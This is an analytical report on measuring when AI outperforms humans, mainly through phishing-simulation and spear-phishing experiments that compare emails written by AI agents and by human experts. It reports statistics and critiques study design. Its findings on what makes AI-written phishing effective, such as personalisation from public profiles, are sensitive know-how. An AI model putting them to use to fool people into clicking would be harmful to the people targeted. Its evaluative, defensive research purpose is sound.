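# Field data and lab benchmarks as ways to detect when AI passes human performance

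## What it means for AI to pass human performance, and two ways to measure it

Employers, regulators and banks want to know when an AI system has become better than people at a particular task. They can find out with a static benchmark or a field measurement. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators use to test a model outside real use. If a stated group of people has taken the same test, their measured performance is the human baseline. A field measurement records results in a real setting, where the cases were not created for the test. Examples include responses to advertisements, losses to fraud and crashes per mile.

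Either method can suggest that AI beats humans, but the results conflict. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored 85 to 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while specialists scored about 70%. It also reports that in 2025 agent evaluations, where a system has to carry out a task in steps, the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Models have improved since, but whether AI appears to beat humans still depends heavily on which tasks the test contains and which people took it.

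### Six things a comparison has to state

People can check the claim that "AI is better than humans at X" only if it specifies the AI system, its elicitation (the prompts, tools and tuning that evaluators use to get its best performance), the task, the group of people it is compared with, the conditions on both sides (time, tools and information), the outcome measured, and the date.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. For years, researchers scored programs that play Atari video games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a standard human baseline, roughly a beginner's score. The program Rainbow reached a median of 200%, which looks superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale, and their median was about 4,400%, far above Rainbow's.

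AI can be compared with a broad sample of adults or with specialists, and neither group is the right choice in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in research experiments, has at least two specialists attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline.

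The meaning of "human" performance can be unclear when a test lets people use AI. The specialists in *TasteVal* had a coding model to write their programs, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, had looser rules. Two people per task worked to a soft limit of four hours and could use the assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the competing agent. Neither side consistently did better, but because the people could use AI, this result does not show that AI ties with unaided people.

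Tests can also fail to elicit a model's best performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. The researchers compare the usual single low-budget score to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A low-budget benchmark can therefore make AI appear to pass human performance later than it did.

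The choice of outcome matters just as much. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel report an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the experiment did not test whether AI chooses employees better. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, 18% more likely to start the job. Yet *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews*, from Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes the same experiment as a tie. Both readings are defensible until someone specifies which outcome counts.

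A claim that AI has passed human performance should include a date because both AI and human performance change. Developers replace models within months, while people learn, tire of a message, or start using AI themselves.

Published comparisons are often weak on these points. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between AI and people robustly, though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

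### The success ratio and the crossing

Let a(t) be the share of attempts at which the AI succeeds in period t, and h(t) the share at which people succeed in the same period. The success ratio is

R(t) = a(t) / h(t)

R is the AI's success rate divided by the human success rate, so a value above 1 means the AI does better. For failures, such as crashes, R is the human rate divided by the AI's, so that a value above 1 still means the AI does better. Both rates should appear alongside R because a ratio of success rates has a ceiling. If people succeed 95% of the time, even a perfect system can't raise R much above 1.05.

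Luck will lift R above 1 in some periods even when the AI is no better, so a single figure above 1 is not enough to establish a crossing. The crossing is the first date when the lower end of R's 95% confidence interval is above 1. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate it will produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. This does not mean that one particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a given range either contains it or does not. This mistake is common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of statistical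 results in every group, from students to experienced researchers.

In a hypothetical experiment, a charity randomly sends each donor a fundraising letter written by either an AI system or a staff member. Each alternative is called an arm.

| Season | Letters per arm | Replies to AI | Replies to staff | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 200 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.43 to 1.50 |
| Summer | 200 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.88 to 2.55 |
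| Autumn | 800 | 120 | 80 | 1.5 | 1.15 to 1.96 |
| Winter | 800 | 120 | 60 | 2.0 | 1.49 to 2.68 |

The intervals come from a standard formula in Hampden-Sydney College's *Relative Risk Example*. The first step is to calculate 1/successes − 1/attempts for each arm and add the two results. For summer that is 1/30 − 1/200 + 1/20 − 1/200, or 0.073. The square root is 0.271, and 1.96 times that is 0.531. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.531 gives 1.70. Dividing R by 1.70 gives the lower end of the interval, 0.88, and multiplying R by 1.70 gives the upper end, 2.55.

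In summer the AI's letters drew 1.5 times as many replies as the staff's, but this did not count as a crossing because 200 letters per arm are too few to rule out luck. The crossing came in autumn, when the ratio was the same but there were four times as many letters. The date of a crossing therefore depends partly on how much data is collected. In winter R rose to 2.0 because of a moving baseline. The AI did no better than in autumn, but donors had become less responsive to the staff's letters.

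Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If the AI and the staff were equally good, each check would have about a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the AI had passed the staff. Over twelve independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one such error would be about 26%. A crossing that later months fail to repeat is therefore suspect.

The human rate has sampling error too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state the uncertainty of the human baseline and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Comparing the human and AI rates requires a confidence interval for their ratio, because checking whether their separate intervals overlap can miss a statistically significant difference. In an example from *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the intervals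 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### Benchmarks and three kinds of field measurement

A static benchmark is convenient for tracking a(t) because the items stay the same, a run needs no customers or victims, and a developer can test a model before releasing it. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found a comparison with a human baseline in only 32.4% of them. The rest provide no h(t), so even very high scores on them can't show that AI has passed human performance. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

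Field measurements come in three kinds. In a randomised field experiment, such as the one on job interviews, chance decides who receives the AI's work and who receives the human's. Researchers can't observe how the same applicant would have fared with the other interviewer, but random assignment lets them compare two groups that are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) adds three conditions: one person's assignment must not affect another's result, everyone must receive the treatment they were assigned, and researchers must record outcomes without selective dropout. The comparison could be spoiled if applicants swapped notes, refused to talk to a machine, or dropped out after talking to one.

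Another kind compares AI and human work already in use, without controlling who uses which. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) rightly claims only an association in its title, because people who adopt AI early may also post more often or know their audience better. A raw comparison would include the effects of these differences in the apparent effect of AI. Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, but List points out that the adjustment rests on assumptions whose failure is often hard to detect.

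The third kind is population statistics, such as total fraud losses or all reported crimes of some type. They measure the harm itself across a whole population, but they usually have no separate AI and human arms, so R can't be computed from them. Fraud losses can rise because criminals make more attempts, because each attempt works better, because victims have more to lose, or because more of them report it.

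"In the field", "randomised" and "repeated over time" are separate properties, and a study can have any one of them without the others. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This test took place in a real setting, but it was run only once and nothing was randomised. A one-off laboratory experiment on students is randomised, but in a setting the experimenter built. A benchmark that evaluators run on every new model is repeated over time, but it is neither randomised nor in the field. Some studies have two of the properties. The interview experiment was randomised in a real setting, and annual fraud figures are collected repeatedly in one.

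Finding out when AI passed human performance takes repeated measurements. The interview experiment gives only one measurement of R for job offers, 1.12. If nobody had measured the ratio before, the AI could have overtaken the recruiters at any time before the experiment.

How far an experiment counts as "field" is also a matter of degree. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, use six factors to judge this: who the subjects are, what information they bring, the goods involved, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the surroundings. An experiment can be realistic on some of these and artificial on others.

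### Validity, uplift and lead time

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle larger numbers. Benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. They also note that an agent that could do the job may fail because it is blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop bots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automated laboratory tests often overestimate ability. Researchers could check each benchmark against the real outcomes it is supposed to represent, but they rarely do, according to *Benchmarked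 Yet Not Measured* (2026). Field data can have the same problem, since a job offer is a real event but only a proxy for a good interview.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places, systems and times. List imagines a retailer that runs a flawless experiment on its Atlanta customers in 2026. The retailer learns about those customers in that year, but anyone who wants to apply the result to Phoenix in 2030 needs more evidence. Applying a result about AI is even harder because the system will also have changed by 2030.

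Uplift is the change in a person's results when AI assists them, as distinct from the AI's results alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that began with 34,340 scientific manuscripts. Authors in one arm received AI-generated feedback on their paper, and authors in the other received none. A design like this can show whether the feedback helps scientists, but not whether the AI reviews papers better than a colleague would, because no colleagues took part as reviewers.

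Lead time is how far ahead of real-world effects a measurement shows that AI has passed human performance. The App Store agent needed one avoidable manual intervention, and the run cost $1,000, of which only $25 went to development. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they published, and advised app stores to prepare for spam submissions at scale. If a wave of spam arrived six months after the test, the lead time would be six months, but if it had begun before the test, the lead time would be negative and the warning useless. A single success like this shows that a task is feasible, but not whether R has passed 1.

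For every case, including driverless cars and a phishing simulation platform that reported AI had passed human performance, we can therefore ask how early the signal came and how far anyone can trust it.

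## A phishing simulation platform that compared AI and human attackers from 2023 to 2025

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers buy harmless imitations from a phishing simulation platform, which sends them to employees' ordinary inboxes and records how each person reacts. Hoxhunt, which sells this kind of training, records a success if the employee reports the email, a miss if the employee does nothing, and a failure if the employee clicks the link.

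The attacker succeeds when an employee clicks, so here a(t) is the share of AI-written emails that drew a click, and h(t) is the same share for emails written by people. Platforms send test emails all year to people who don't know which emails are tests, so they can measure R repeatedly in a real setting at little cost.

A click is only a proxy for a successful attack, though. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports that another platform, Fortra, sent simulated phishing to 14 million recipients. Of these, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, so most people who clicked did not give up a password. An AI whose emails draw more clicks than a human's may therefore not collect more passwords.

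### The three rounds

Hoxhunt compared AI with its red team, professionals who imitate criminal attackers. In the March 2023 round, the red team and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had one afternoon to write emails from the same prompt. Hoxhunt sent four human and four AI emails to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries. The emails used only simple text because ChatGPT could not imitate logos. The failure rate was 4.2% for the human emails and 2.9% for the AI emails. IBM's security team also found that people did better than AI that year, with click rates of 14% for a human email and 11% for an AI one, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*.

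By November 2024 Hoxhunt had replaced the single prompt with an AI agent, which it kept refining. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports two rounds with this agent.

| Round | AI system | Stated sample | AI failure rate | Human failure rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT, one prompt | 53,127 users; 4 AI and 4 human emails | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
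| November 2024 | Agent | 70,000 AI emails | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | Refined agent | 70,000 AI emails | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |

For the two later rounds, Hoxhunt did not state how many human-written emails it sent, how many different texts either side used, how many employers took part, or whether it assigned emails to recipients at random. The 2.5 million users it mentions are the pool it drew on, not the number of emails. Even the AI count is uncertain, because Hoxhunt's *AI Phishing Attacks Now 24% More Effective Than Humans*, a podcast page about the same result, gives "50,000+" simulations.

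The date when AI passed people at phishing depends on who receives the emails, and for novices it came earlier than in the overall rates. In November 2024 the agent was already better than the red team at fooling novices, while the red team was much better against users with more than six months of training. By March 2025 the agent did at least as well as the red team at every skill level.

### What the 55% improvement means

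Hoxhunt summarised the series as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to the human red team. It added the AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025, which gives a change of 55 percentage points. The ratio of the AI's effectiveness to the red team's rose from 0.69 to 1.24, an improvement of about 80%.

The same table also lists a "142% decline" in the red team's performance relative to the AI's, but a positive quantity can't fall by more than 100%. Hoxhunt seems to have calculated the percentage change from the red team's 44.8% lead in 2023 to its 19% deficit in 2025. The ratio of the human rate to the AI rate fell by 44%, from 1.45 to 0.81.

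Hoxhunt (2023) made a similar error when it announced that people had outperformed AI by 69%. Dividing the AI success rate (2.9) by the human rate (4.2) gives 0.69, which means the AI had 69% of the human success rate. The human lead was 45%, close to the 44.8% that Infosecurity Magazine's *Humans Still More Effective Than ChatGPT at Phishing* reports. None of these errors changes who was ahead, but they show why R should be recalculated from the two rates.

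### Whether the AI rose or the human rate fell

Logarithms can separate the AI's contribution to a change in R from that of a moving baseline. Since R = a/h, the change in ln R between an earlier period 0 and a later period 1 is

ln R₁ − ln R₀ = ln(a₁/a₀) + ln(h₀/h₁)

The AI part, ln(a₁/a₀), is positive when the AI's rate rises, and the human part, ln(h₀/h₁), is positive when the human rate falls. For the whole series, the AI part is ln(2.78/2.9), or −0.04, and the human part is ln(4.2/2.25), or +0.62.

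| Period | AI part | Human part | Change in ln R |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to November 2024 | −0.32 | +0.60 | +0.28 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Whole series | −0.04 | +0.62 | +0.58 |

AI overtook the human attackers over the two years only because the click rate on the human attackers' emails fell. AI emails drew slightly fewer clicks in 2025 than in 2023. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, R would have been 0.66 in March 2025, a little lower than when the series began.

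In the last four months, by contrast, the AI's rate rose from 2.1% to 2.78% while the human rate barely moved, so the AI's rise accounts for about 93% of the change in ln R. Hoxhunt rounded the November rates to one decimal place, so the true share could be between roughly 85% and 100%.

In *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (May 2025), Osterman Research interpreted the falling human rate as a sign that people had become almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing. It also noted that the AI's rate had not returned to its 2023 level, and said that another round would show whether the AI's rate kept rising or people learned to spot AI emails too.

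Hoxhunt had already cautioned in its April report that the absolute rates were less informative than the relative ones, because the move from prompts to agents made 2023 a poor reference point for 2025. This is a fair reason not to compare 2.9% with 2.78%, but it also weakens the 55% headline figure, which is measured from 2023 too.

There is still a good argument for relying on the ratio. Suppose employees became more resistant to every kind of phishing, so that any given email fooled 46% fewer people in 2025 than in 2023. The click rate for a red team of constant skill would then have fallen from 4.2% to 2.25%, which matches the observed drop. The click rate for an AI of constant skill would have fallen from 2.9% to about 1.55%, but the AI's actual rate in 2025 was 2.78%, which is 79% higher. On this assumption, the AI overtook the red team entirely because it improved, even though its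 click rate hardly changed.

The same figures also fit a less flattering explanation, that employees were no more resistant and the human emails of 2025 were less effective than the four from 2023. The split into AI and human parts is only arithmetic, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Evidence from elsewhere makes it doubtful that training alone halved the human rate. Hoxhunt found in 2023 that failure rates fell from over 14% among less trained users to between 2% and 4% among experienced ones. Baker and Cartier (2026), in *Phishing Trends Report*, Hoxhunt's annual survey, add that failure rates keep falling even though the platform sends harder simulations as users improve. But independent studies of other training programmes found much less:

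- Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment for eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Training that followed a failed test lowered failure rates by only 1.7% on average, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*.
- Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned training to 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicks.
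- *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study, found that simulated phishing with voluntary training made employees more susceptible.

A change in the emails could easily have halved the rate. At the financial technology firm, 7.0% of employees clicked on easy test emails and 15.0% on hard ones. In the healthcare experiment, failure rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a talk about that experiment, Dameff (2025) said, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" The mix of tests can also raise a baseline. Pistachio's *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) describes a click rate that rose six months into training, when employees got more tests and a larger share of them were hard.

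Hoxhunt could have checked whether the recipients had changed by resending some of the 2023 emails in each later round to users with similar training. Fewer clicks on the same emails would have shown a change in the recipients. Without that check, the comparison between November 2024 and March 2025 is better evidence of AI progress than the two-year trend, because Hoxhunt used an agent in both rounds and the rate for human attackers was almost steady.

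An employer needs the absolute rate to know how many of its staff an AI email will fool, and nothing in the series shows that this rate was higher in 2025 than in 2023. The ratio is still needed to judge whether a criminal would do better to use AI than to hire a skilled writer.

### How much of the March 2025 gap could be luck

Hoxhunt published no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them by assuming that the red team also sent 70,000 emails per round. In March 2025, AI emails would then have received about 1,946 clicks and human ones 1,575. The gap of 0.53 percentage points is 6.3 times its standard error, and the 95% interval for R runs from 1.16 to 1.32, so AI would clearly have passed the red team. Even if the red team had sent only 10,000 emails, the gap would be about 3 standard errors. For November 2024, with 70,000 emails on each side, the interval is 0.85 to 0.98, so the red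 team would still have been ahead.

These calculations treat every email as an independent trial, like a separate toss of a coin. Real results come in clusters. One careless employee may click several times, one employer's staff may all have had the same training, and one good email may go to thousands of people. A standard correction is to calculate the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

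Here m is the number of emails in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of emails divided by the design effect. The March 2025 gap would stop being statistically significant at a design effect of about 10, when 70,000 emails would be only as informative as 6,700 independent ones.

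*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees, about ten each. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, against 9.25% for those who had not. The difference suggests a correlation (ρ) of about 0.11 between results for the same employee and a design effect of about 2, so the emails provided about as much information as 98,000 independent ones. The study clustered its standard errors by employee to allow for this. The problem is probably smaller for Hoxhunt, since 70,000 emails spread over a pool of 2.5 million users would seldom reach the same person twice.

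Clustering by employer could weaken the result more because the clusters are so large. If Hoxhunt had drawn each side's 70,000 emails from a separate set of 100 employers, each employer would have received 700. A ρ of just 0.01 would then give a design effect of 8 and reduce the gap from 6.3 standard errors to 2.2. A ρ of 0.02 would reduce it to 1.6, too small to rule out luck. Most of this problem would disappear if every employer received both kinds of email in equal proportion.

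The number of different email texts probably matters most, because click rates vary so much from one email to another. If the click rates of individual emails by the same writer typically differ from that writer's average by half of that average, the red team's apparently large lead in 2023, with four texts per side, would be only about one standard error. That assumption is moderate compared with the range in the healthcare experiment. Pairing each AI email with a human one may reduce the error somewhat, but four pairs are still very few for a general claim about AI and people, however many users received the emails.

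On the same assumption, the March 2025 gap would remain significant if each side had used about 48 different texts. If the agent wrote a new text for every recipient, about 24 human-written texts would be enough. A professional red team could well have had that many in its library. The result may therefore be sound, but nobody outside the company can check it.

More data would not correct for a difference in the mix of users between the two groups. If novices fail 14% of the time and experienced users 2%, an AI group with 4.4 percentage points more novices than the human group would produce the whole March 2025 gap, even if the emails were equally effective. Randomly assigning users to the groups would prevent this. Hoxhunt found that the agent matched or beat the red team at every skill level, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did not give rates for each level.

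### What the series compared

Hoxhunt did not test one AI system against a fixed human opponent across its rounds. In 2023 it tested a single prompt on GPT-3.5 and said that better prompts would probably give better results, so some of the later improvement may come from better elicitation. The agent also received each recipient's role and country, so the results don't separate the quality of its writing from the effect of personalisation.

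The agent wrote new phishing emails and also revised existing human-written ones to make them more effective. The revision task is closer to a measure of uplift than to a contest between AI and people, because the AI starts from the red team's work. Hoxhunt reported one failure rate for both tasks together, so if the revised emails did much better than the new ones, R for the agent working alone could have been below 1 in March 2025.

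The recipients were also unusual because they were all customers of Hoxhunt, which sends a simulation about every ten days. Their failure rates of 2% to 3% were far below the 10.4% that Rozema and Davis measured and the 12.47% at the university. The ratio might differ for people with less practice. Osterman Research suggested repeating the study with employees from conventional training programmes, which would have tested this.

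Click rates can also be inflated because, as Rozema and Davis warn, security software sometimes opens links automatically and registers a click that no person made. If this added half a percentage point to both rates in March 2025, the real R would be 1.30 instead of 1.24. False clicks that add the same amount to both rates therefore make a lead look smaller and can't create one.

Finally, Hoxhunt had a commercial interest in the result. Its report on the March 2025 round ends with an advertisement for the agent as a product. To its credit, the company published results that favoured people in 2023, but those also came with an argument for buying training. Hoxhunt chose the agent, the human emails, the users and when to publish. A company that monitors its results continuously and announces the first favourable one is more likely to report a false crossing, and clustering would make that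 risk larger than one would infer from the nominal 6.3 standard errors.

### Testing after March 2025

A later round that repeated the result would answer many of these doubts. Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page updated in July 2026, claims that the company's agents beat elite red teams again in "2026 testing". The page gives no failure rates or sample sizes, and cites the company's 2026 *Phishing Trends Report* as its source. The web edition of that report, by Baker and Cartier, has no table of clicks on AI and human emails. The claim supports the direction of the March 2025 result, but there are no figures from which to calculate R.

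The last published rates therefore date from March 2025. If AI did overtake the human attackers, it did so between November 2024 and March 2025, judging by the rates from those two months. At that time, AI wrote less than 5% of the real phishing that got past email filters.

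## Controlled phishing experiments and why they disagree

Two academic experiments compared AI with human experts at spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient). Unlike Hoxhunt, the researchers published how they assigned people to emails and how many people clicked. One experiment ended in a near tie, and in the other a human expert drew more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI. Neither result matches Hoxhunt's March 2025 round, in which the AI led by 24%.

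### An apparent tie among 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

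| Group | What the group received | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | One old spam email, adapted | 3 of 26 | 11.5% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| AI | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 53.8% |
| AI with human help | A different email for each person, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56.0% |

For both AI groups, an automated system collected public information about each volunteer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. In the group where people could correct the AI's work, they changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a few words. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same four rates, rounded to 12%, 54%, 54% and 56%.

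The preprint concludes that the AI "performed on par with human experts", but the experiment does not establish parity. The AI's click rate differs from the experts' by only 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval that extends about 28 points either way. The success ratio R is 0.99, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.66, so the experiment cannot rule out that the AI was 40% less effective than the experts or 66% more effective.

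The researchers chose the sample size to detect large effects, and it was big enough to distinguish 54% from 12%. But with about 25 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 35 points or more. To narrow the uncertainty to 5 points either way, each group would need about 760 people.

The human result is also less reliable than the label "human experts" suggests, because everyone in that group received the same email. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link covered much more of the text than the researchers intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version. Counting only the correct version raises R to 1.40, with an interval from 0.65 to 3.04. Groups this small often differ by chance, so the formatting error may not have caused the extra clicks, but it could have determined whether the AI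 appeared to tie or to win.

Many volunteers may never have seen their email, because only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. The click rates therefore depend partly on how many people in each group were reading their email, which adds more noise to a comparison of 26 people with 24.

### A German university where the human expert won

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes a much larger experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig. The researchers collected 7,741 staff email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. They randomly chose 100 of these 4,010 people to receive a personalised email written by a human expert and 600 to receive a generic email with the same text for everyone. The other 3,310 received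 personalised emails written by language models. The 3,731 people for whom they found no public information received only generic emails.

The human expert, a senior researcher who specialised in phishing and security, worked from the same information as the models and spent five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each recipient.

| Email | All recipients: clicks of delivered | Rate | Only people with public information | Rate |
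|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, human | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, human | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% | 14 of 283 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% | 18 of 264 | 6.8% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. Its other three overall rates are shares of emails delivered, and on that basis the AI's rate is 10.4%.

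For personalised emails, R is 0.43, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.62. The human rate, 24 clicks out of 99, has an interval from about 17% to 34%. Even 17% is well above the AI's rate, so luck in the choice of recipients can't explain the human lead.

Among generic emails, neither the human nor the AI version clearly did better (R = 0.91, interval 0.66 to 1.25). The test used only one email of each kind. The human email was a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier phishing training, and the AI email was a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A different pair of emails could easily have given another result.

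Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, with a ratio of 2.74. That ratio matches the rate for all personalised emails, including the human expert's, divided by the rate for all generic ones. The two groups of recipients also differed, because most people who received generic emails had no public information online. Among people who did have such information, personalisation still helped, but by less. The AI's personalised emails drew 1.8 times as many clicks as generic emails written by either the AI or the expert, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.5.

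The experiment had three important limits. One expert wrote all the human emails. The AI emails came from small open models run on the researchers' own hardware, partly to protect staff privacy. The university had also warned everyone a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The warning would have changed R only if it protected people better against one kind of email than the other.

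### Testing four explanations for the disagreement

| Comparison | AI emails personalised? | Human emails personalised? | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | By role and country | Not stated | 1.24 | Not published |
| Heiding and colleagues | For each person | For the group only | 0.99 | 0.60 to 1.66 |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | No | No | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.25 |
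| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | For each person | For each person | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.62 |

**Model and elicitation.** The AI did better where its developers had put more work into it. Hoxhunt had refined its agent over several months. Heiding and colleagues compared several commercial models and extensively tested the instructions they gave them. Czybik and colleagues deliberately avoided such tuning, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. When they tried ChatGPT with a few consenting people, it produced better profiles of them than the local models had.

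The German results contain another sign of weak elicitation. The AI's click rate was about 12% for people with a small or medium amount of information online, but only 6.3% for those with the most. The researchers found that the models tended to lose specific details when given more material. People with a large public profile may also be more careful. But even if the AI had achieved a 12.4% click rate with everyone, R would have been only 0.51, so poor handling of long profiles explains only a small part of the human lead. A stronger model might, however, have written better emails from short profiles too.

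Czybik and colleagues treat the human click rate as an upper limit on what better models could achieve. The experiment doesn't support this limit, because a model could do better than one expert with two minutes to write. The models in both experiments are from early 2025 or earlier, so neither result shows how well a 2026 model would do.

The German expert may have been unusually good. One writer's results cannot show how much experts differ, but we can calculate how much they would have to differ to undermine the general claim that experts beat this AI. The expert's lead would no longer be statistically significant if individual experts' click rates typically differed from the expert average by 5.6 percentage points, about a quarter of this expert's rate.

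That much variation is plausible. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants, click rates were as high as 79% for human-written emails and 44% for GPT-4's, according to Czybik and colleagues. In the later experiment, both rates were 54%. When we split the narrowing of this gap with logarithms, as for Hoxhunt's series, about two thirds of it comes from the lower human rate. The participants and emails also changed between the experiments, so the narrowing is weak evidence that AI improved, although the preprint presents it as AI progress.

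It is less clear that a difference between experts explains Hoxhunt's opposite result. Hoxhunt's red team were professional attackers, while the German expert had to work very quickly. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote personalised emails by hand for four people, they needed about 34 minutes for each. With that much time, the German expert might have won by more.

If only the AI personalises its emails, an experiment can't separate the quality of its writing from the value of the information it used. This confounding affects the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which the AI and the human experts tied. The AI wrote to each volunteer individually, while the experts wrote one email for students and researchers in general. About 40% of survey respondents in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

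In the German experiment, among recipients with public information available about them, the human expert's personalised emails drew 4.9 times as many clicks as the generic human email (interval 2.6 to 9.1). For AI emails, the ratio was only 1.5 (interval 0.96 to 2.4). The expert therefore outperformed the AI only when both could use information about the recipient. This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the generic AI email, while smaller models wrote the personalised ones.

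Larger trials also suggest that AI and people perform similarly at phishing when neither personalises the emails. Czybik and colleagues review two such trials, both from 2025. Bethany and colleagues sent emails to 9,129 people at a university and found that AI could match human-written lateral phishing, which appears to come from inside the recipient's organisation. Weinz and colleagues sent emails to 36,699 people at organisations of different sizes, and AI did better than traditional phishing in some cases. Both trials used fixed templates, so they compared only a few texts despite their size.

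Hoxhunt's agent was given each recipient's role and country, but Hoxhunt did not say whether the red team used the same information. If the red team did not, a 24% increase in the AI's click rate from personalisation would be enough to explain its whole lead. The German estimate of this effect for AI emails was about 50%, though very uncertain. Without personalisation, Hoxhunt's AI might have done no better than its red team, or worse.

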